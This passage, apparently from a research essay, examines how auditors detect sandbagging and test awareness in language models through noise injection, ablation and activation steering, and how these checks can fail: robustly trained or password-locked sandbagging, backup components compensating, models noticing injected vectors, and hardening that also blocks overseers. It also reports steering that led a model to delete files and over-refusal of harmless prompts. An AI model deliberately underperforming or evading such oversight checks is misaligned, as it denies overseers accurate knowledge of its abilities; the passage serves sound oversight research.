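improvement ratio = highest accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

The ratio can't fall below 1, because the noise levels include zero. These results are typical, except for the last row, which is the most extreme:

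| Model and test | Ratio, normal instructions | Ratio, told to underperform |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.04 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |

The ratio was significantly higher for the sandbagging model in all 15 combinations of model and test that were measured repeatedly. But a higher score doesn't always mean that the noise revealed knowledge. A ratio of 10.29 is possible only if the model scored below 10% without noise. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so noise that merely turned its answers into guesses would have multiplied its score by at least 2.5. A result in the 2025 version avoids this problem. Noise brought out the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, in a setting where it underperformed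 without being told to.

The test works only if the model doesn't compensate for the damage to its sandbagging. Suppose a model could answer 80% of the questions but deliberately answers only 30%. At some noise level, the sandbagging stops and the model loses 10 points of real ability, so its score rises from 30% to 70%. If later layers restored the sandbagging, the score would stay at 30% and the model would look weak. The test works better when the underlying ability is robust, because more of it survives the noise. Overseers therefore need the sandbagging to be more fragile than the ability it hides. Refusal was similarly fragile in several of the chat models that Zhang and colleagues tested with noise. This fragility makes refusal unsafe, but the same weakness in sandbagging can help overseers.

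Sandbagging that comes from training may be less fragile. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and another team tried to identify them among harmless decoys. After the game, the researchers tried a version of the noise test on the two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.04 on tasks where they did well, a difference too small and inconsistent to be useful. Models that had only been told to underperform typically had a ratio of about 2.

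This doesn't show that Cedar and Oak repaired their sandbagging, because training may instead have spread it over more of the weights, which would be passive robustness. Taylor and colleagues also used a restricted kind of noise, added through LoRA matrices, so the test wasn't quite the same.

Fine-tuning on a single correct answer worked far better, raising Oak's accuracy by about 35 percentage points on the one task where it sandbagged, compared with 13 points from the password. But it also raised one harmless model's score on another test by 10 points, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Reading the models' answers was even less reliable, because the sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no sandbagging, but the monitoring could have missed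 this kind if it relied mainly on what the model wrote.

### Ablations that understate a component's importance

An auditor might ablate a component to see whether a model needs it to recognise tests or to deceive. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, the auditor may conclude that the component plays no part. But a backup component may have taken over, as happened when the name mover heads in GPT-2 small were ablated.

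Researchers can check for compensation by measuring the component's direct effect as well as its total effect. In a long task, this requires choosing a decisive moment, such as the token where the model starts either a command to delete a file or a refusal. If the direct effect is much larger, the total effect understates the component's contribution.

Neither number is enough alone. A component that recognises a test may affect the output only through later components, so its direct effect would be almost zero even if the component is important. But the direct effect overstates a component's role in the intact model if a later layer normally erases most of its contribution. If both numbers are small, the auditor could ablate the component together with its likely backups.

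This ambiguity affects Rivera and Africa's results on models they trained to detect steering. Ablating attention heads in Gemma 2 9B hardly changed how often the model detected an injected vector, which they take as evidence against a small, localised circuit. They have other evidence for a distributed mechanism, but the ablations would have given the same result if backup heads had compensated for the ablated ones.

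### Steering that seems to have no effect

If steering against test awareness doesn't change a model's behaviour, the behaviour may not depend on that awareness. Or the later layers may have removed the vector before it could have an effect. To tell these apart, an overseer can read the activations further down. With v for the steering vector, α for its strength and h for the activation at a later layer, the share of the push that remains along v is

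retained = v · (h(steered) − h(unsteered)) / (α v · v)

Both runs should process the same text, such as a transcript the model has already written, because different words would also change h. If the push had a length of 8 along v and 6 remains after a few layers, the retained fraction is 0.75. If the fraction is close to 1 near the output and behaviour hasn't changed, that would suggest the model doesn't rely on this direction.

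A value close to 0 is harder to interpret. The layers may have cancelled the vector, or they may have turned it into something else, as Rivera and Africa's models turned many different vectors towards one direction. The total length of the difference between the two activations helps distinguish these cases, since cancellation would make it small too. A probe for test awareness, trained on unsteered runs and applied to the later layers, would also help.

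Overseers should also try a range of strengths, because a vector that does nothing at one strength may work at a slightly higher one if the activation sits on a plateau. Anthropic tuned its strengths by hand for the largest effect without serious damage, and had to use a lower strength in longer conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that more systematic tuning would increase confidence in the results. Overseers have to read the whole answer too, because a model may begin to misbehave and then correct itself, as in endogenous steering resistance.

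In the financial crimes scenarios, steering never produced misaligned actions. Some vectors did make Sonnet 4.5 mention testing less often, so later layers can't have cancelled them entirely. Anthropic regards the lack of misaligned actions as a sign that the model is genuinely well behaved. But the model mentioned testing in only 10% of these cases before steering, so there may have been little awareness to remove. Or the vectors may have made the model mention testing less without making it less aware of being tested.

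A steering test can also miss misaligned behavior because it uses too few prompts, even if the model does not compensate. If a vector produces no misaligned actions on 100 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence and assuming that the prompts represent the scenarios of interest. With 50 prompts, it could be as high as about 6%.

### Models that notice the intervention

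Some models can report that someone has injected a vector into their activations. If a model could use this information, steering it to be less aware of tests might have the opposite effect, because the steering would itself be a sign of a test. Rivera and Africa therefore argue that evaluators should not assume that steering goes unnoticed. However, there is no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 noticed the vectors in Anthropic's experiment, and the models trained to detect steering were no better at resisting it.

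The usual check is to repeat the test with random vectors of the same length. If these change the behaviour just as much, the model is reacting to the disturbance rather than to the loss of test awareness. But a model that has learned to ignore random vectors, as Rivera and Africa's models did, could behave normally in this check and still react to the steering in the real test.

Vectors for irrelevant concepts are a better control because they are meaningful but unrelated to tests. Anthropic used something close to this. It steered along ten random sparse autoencoder features, with the same length as the ten chosen features, and saw no misaligned actions on the honeypots. This makes it unlikely that just any strong, meaningful disturbance would have caused the misbehaviour. The comparison is less exact for the four vectors made from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic did not standardise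 their lengths.

### Steering results that don't survive further training

A result from one version of a model may not hold for the next. Fine-tuning undid much of the effect of Glass and colleagues' refusal edits, so a developer that writes a safety trait into the weights in a similar way should retest it after every later round of training. A vector that the developer adds while the model runs can also become outdated, because training may change the direction that represents the trait. The developer should therefore test both the old vector and a newly computed one. If only the new one works, the direction has moved. If neither works, the model may have learned to produce or suppress the behaviour in another way.

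Anthropic compared two versions of Sonnet 4.5 from different points in its training. Steering raised the rate of misaligned actions much more in the earlier version, in some cases above Claude Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

However, the same steering strength may have removed a smaller share of the final version's awareness of testing, which weakens the comparison. Almost every vector eliminated mentions of testing in the earlier version, but the final version mentioned testing more often before steering, and its representations of testing had become stronger during post-training. A fairer comparison would adjust the steering strength until both versions mentioned testing equally often, then compare their behaviour. If the final version still behaved better, Anthropic's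 conclusion would have much stronger support.

### Failures that compensation doesn't explain

Steering can fail even if no layer counteracts it. *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) reports that steering vectors stopped working after small changes to the prompt. Le and Le steered five models, with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, towards personality traits and tested them with yes-or-no questions. A search algorithm then replaced words in the questions with synonyms or changed a few letters, to find a version with a similar meaning to which the steered model no longer gave the intended answer.

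They report that the share of questions on which steering pushed the answer in the right direction fell by up to 64%. When they made the same kinds of changes to the examples used to compute the vectors, the layer that a standard method recommended for steering moved by up to 17 positions. An overseer who chose the layer and vector on one set of prompts could therefore get a weak result on another, even if the model did not compensate for the steering.

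Some of their other figures are less informative about steering. On questions about following a religion, Qwen3-14B gave the intended answer an average probability of 0.81 both without steering and with one type of vector. Changing the wording lowered it to 0.25. Since the vector had added nothing on average, the drop mainly shows that the new wording changed the model's own answer. The 0.25 also partly reflects the method, because the search stopped once the probability fell below 0.3. The wording changes were also chosen deliberately, so ordinary typing errors would probably do less harm. Le and Le also cite earlier findings that a vector can push some inputs the opposite way, so an average effect near zero may be the result of large effects in both directions canceling out.

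Steering can also do too much. For each harmful request, Canesse and colleagues wrote ten harmless prompts that shared its structure or some of its words, and counted how many the steered model still answered. The methods in the table differ in how selectively they push towards refusal. AST does so on every prompt, CAST only when the activations match a chosen pattern, and AlphaSteer through a learned rule meant to leave ordinary prompts alone:

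| Model | Steering | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 18.2% | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 40.1% | 98.6% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | AlphaSteer | 92.5% | 94.2% | 61.6% |

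With CAST, the share of similar harmless prompts that two models answered fell by 22 to 26 percentage points, although their MMLU scores hardly changed. A developer who tested only general ability would have missed this drop. AlphaSteer was much more selective in Qwen2.5-3B, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by almost five points. Compensation can't explain these side effects, since a model that cancelled the vector would have kept answering the harmless prompts.

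The vectors in Anthropic's experiments may also be imprecise. The researchers couldn't rule out that a vector for test awareness also contained something related to good behaviour, in which case steering against it would directly cause misbehaviour. They think this unlikely, because the prompts used to create the vectors didn't mention good or bad behaviour. They also suggest that steering may simply have impaired the model's reasoning when it deleted the files, since the model didn't discuss the ethics of deleting them.

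### The hardening dilemma

A steering vector passes through the same layers whether an overseer or an attacker adds it. Training a model to resist attacks on its activations could therefore also make the model harder to test with steering. How much harder probably depends on what the training changes.

Training against random noise might make the model less sensitive to perturbations in general. This would also weaken steering vectors that suppress test awareness, and it might stop the noise test from detecting sandbagging. Refusal feature training is more specific, so those vectors might work as well as before unless they overlap with the refusal direction. A developer who adds a decoy would know about it and could correct for it, but an outside auditor might measure the decoy and draw the wrong conclusion about how the model refuses.

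We know of no study that has measured both effects on the same hardened model. Rivera and Africa come closest, because they steered models before and after additional training. But they trained the models to detect vectors, not to resist them, and tested only vectors towards wrong answers and harmful compliance. Nguyen and colleagues steered both towards and away from refusal, but in models with ordinary safety training.

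A direct test would need a model with a known hidden behaviour, because otherwise a negative result could mean that there was nothing to find. Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, mentions training models that act differently during evaluations, and these would be suitable, as would Taylor and colleagues' password-locked models. Researchers could harden one copy and give another the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. For each copy they would compute new vectors and find the strength at which an attacker's vector makes the model answer half of a set of harmful requests, and the strength at which an overseer's vector exposes the hidden behaviour half of the time. Two ratios would then describe the trade-off:

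protection = attacker's strength, hardened copy / attacker's strength, control copy

cost to oversight = overseer's strength, hardened copy / overseer's strength, control copy

If hardening a model forced attackers to steer it four times as hard but didn't force overseers to steer any harder, overseers would lose nothing. If both had to steer four times as hard, the hardening would have made the model equally resistant to everyone. Overseers could sometimes steer harder to make up for this, but only until the steering made the model incoherent.
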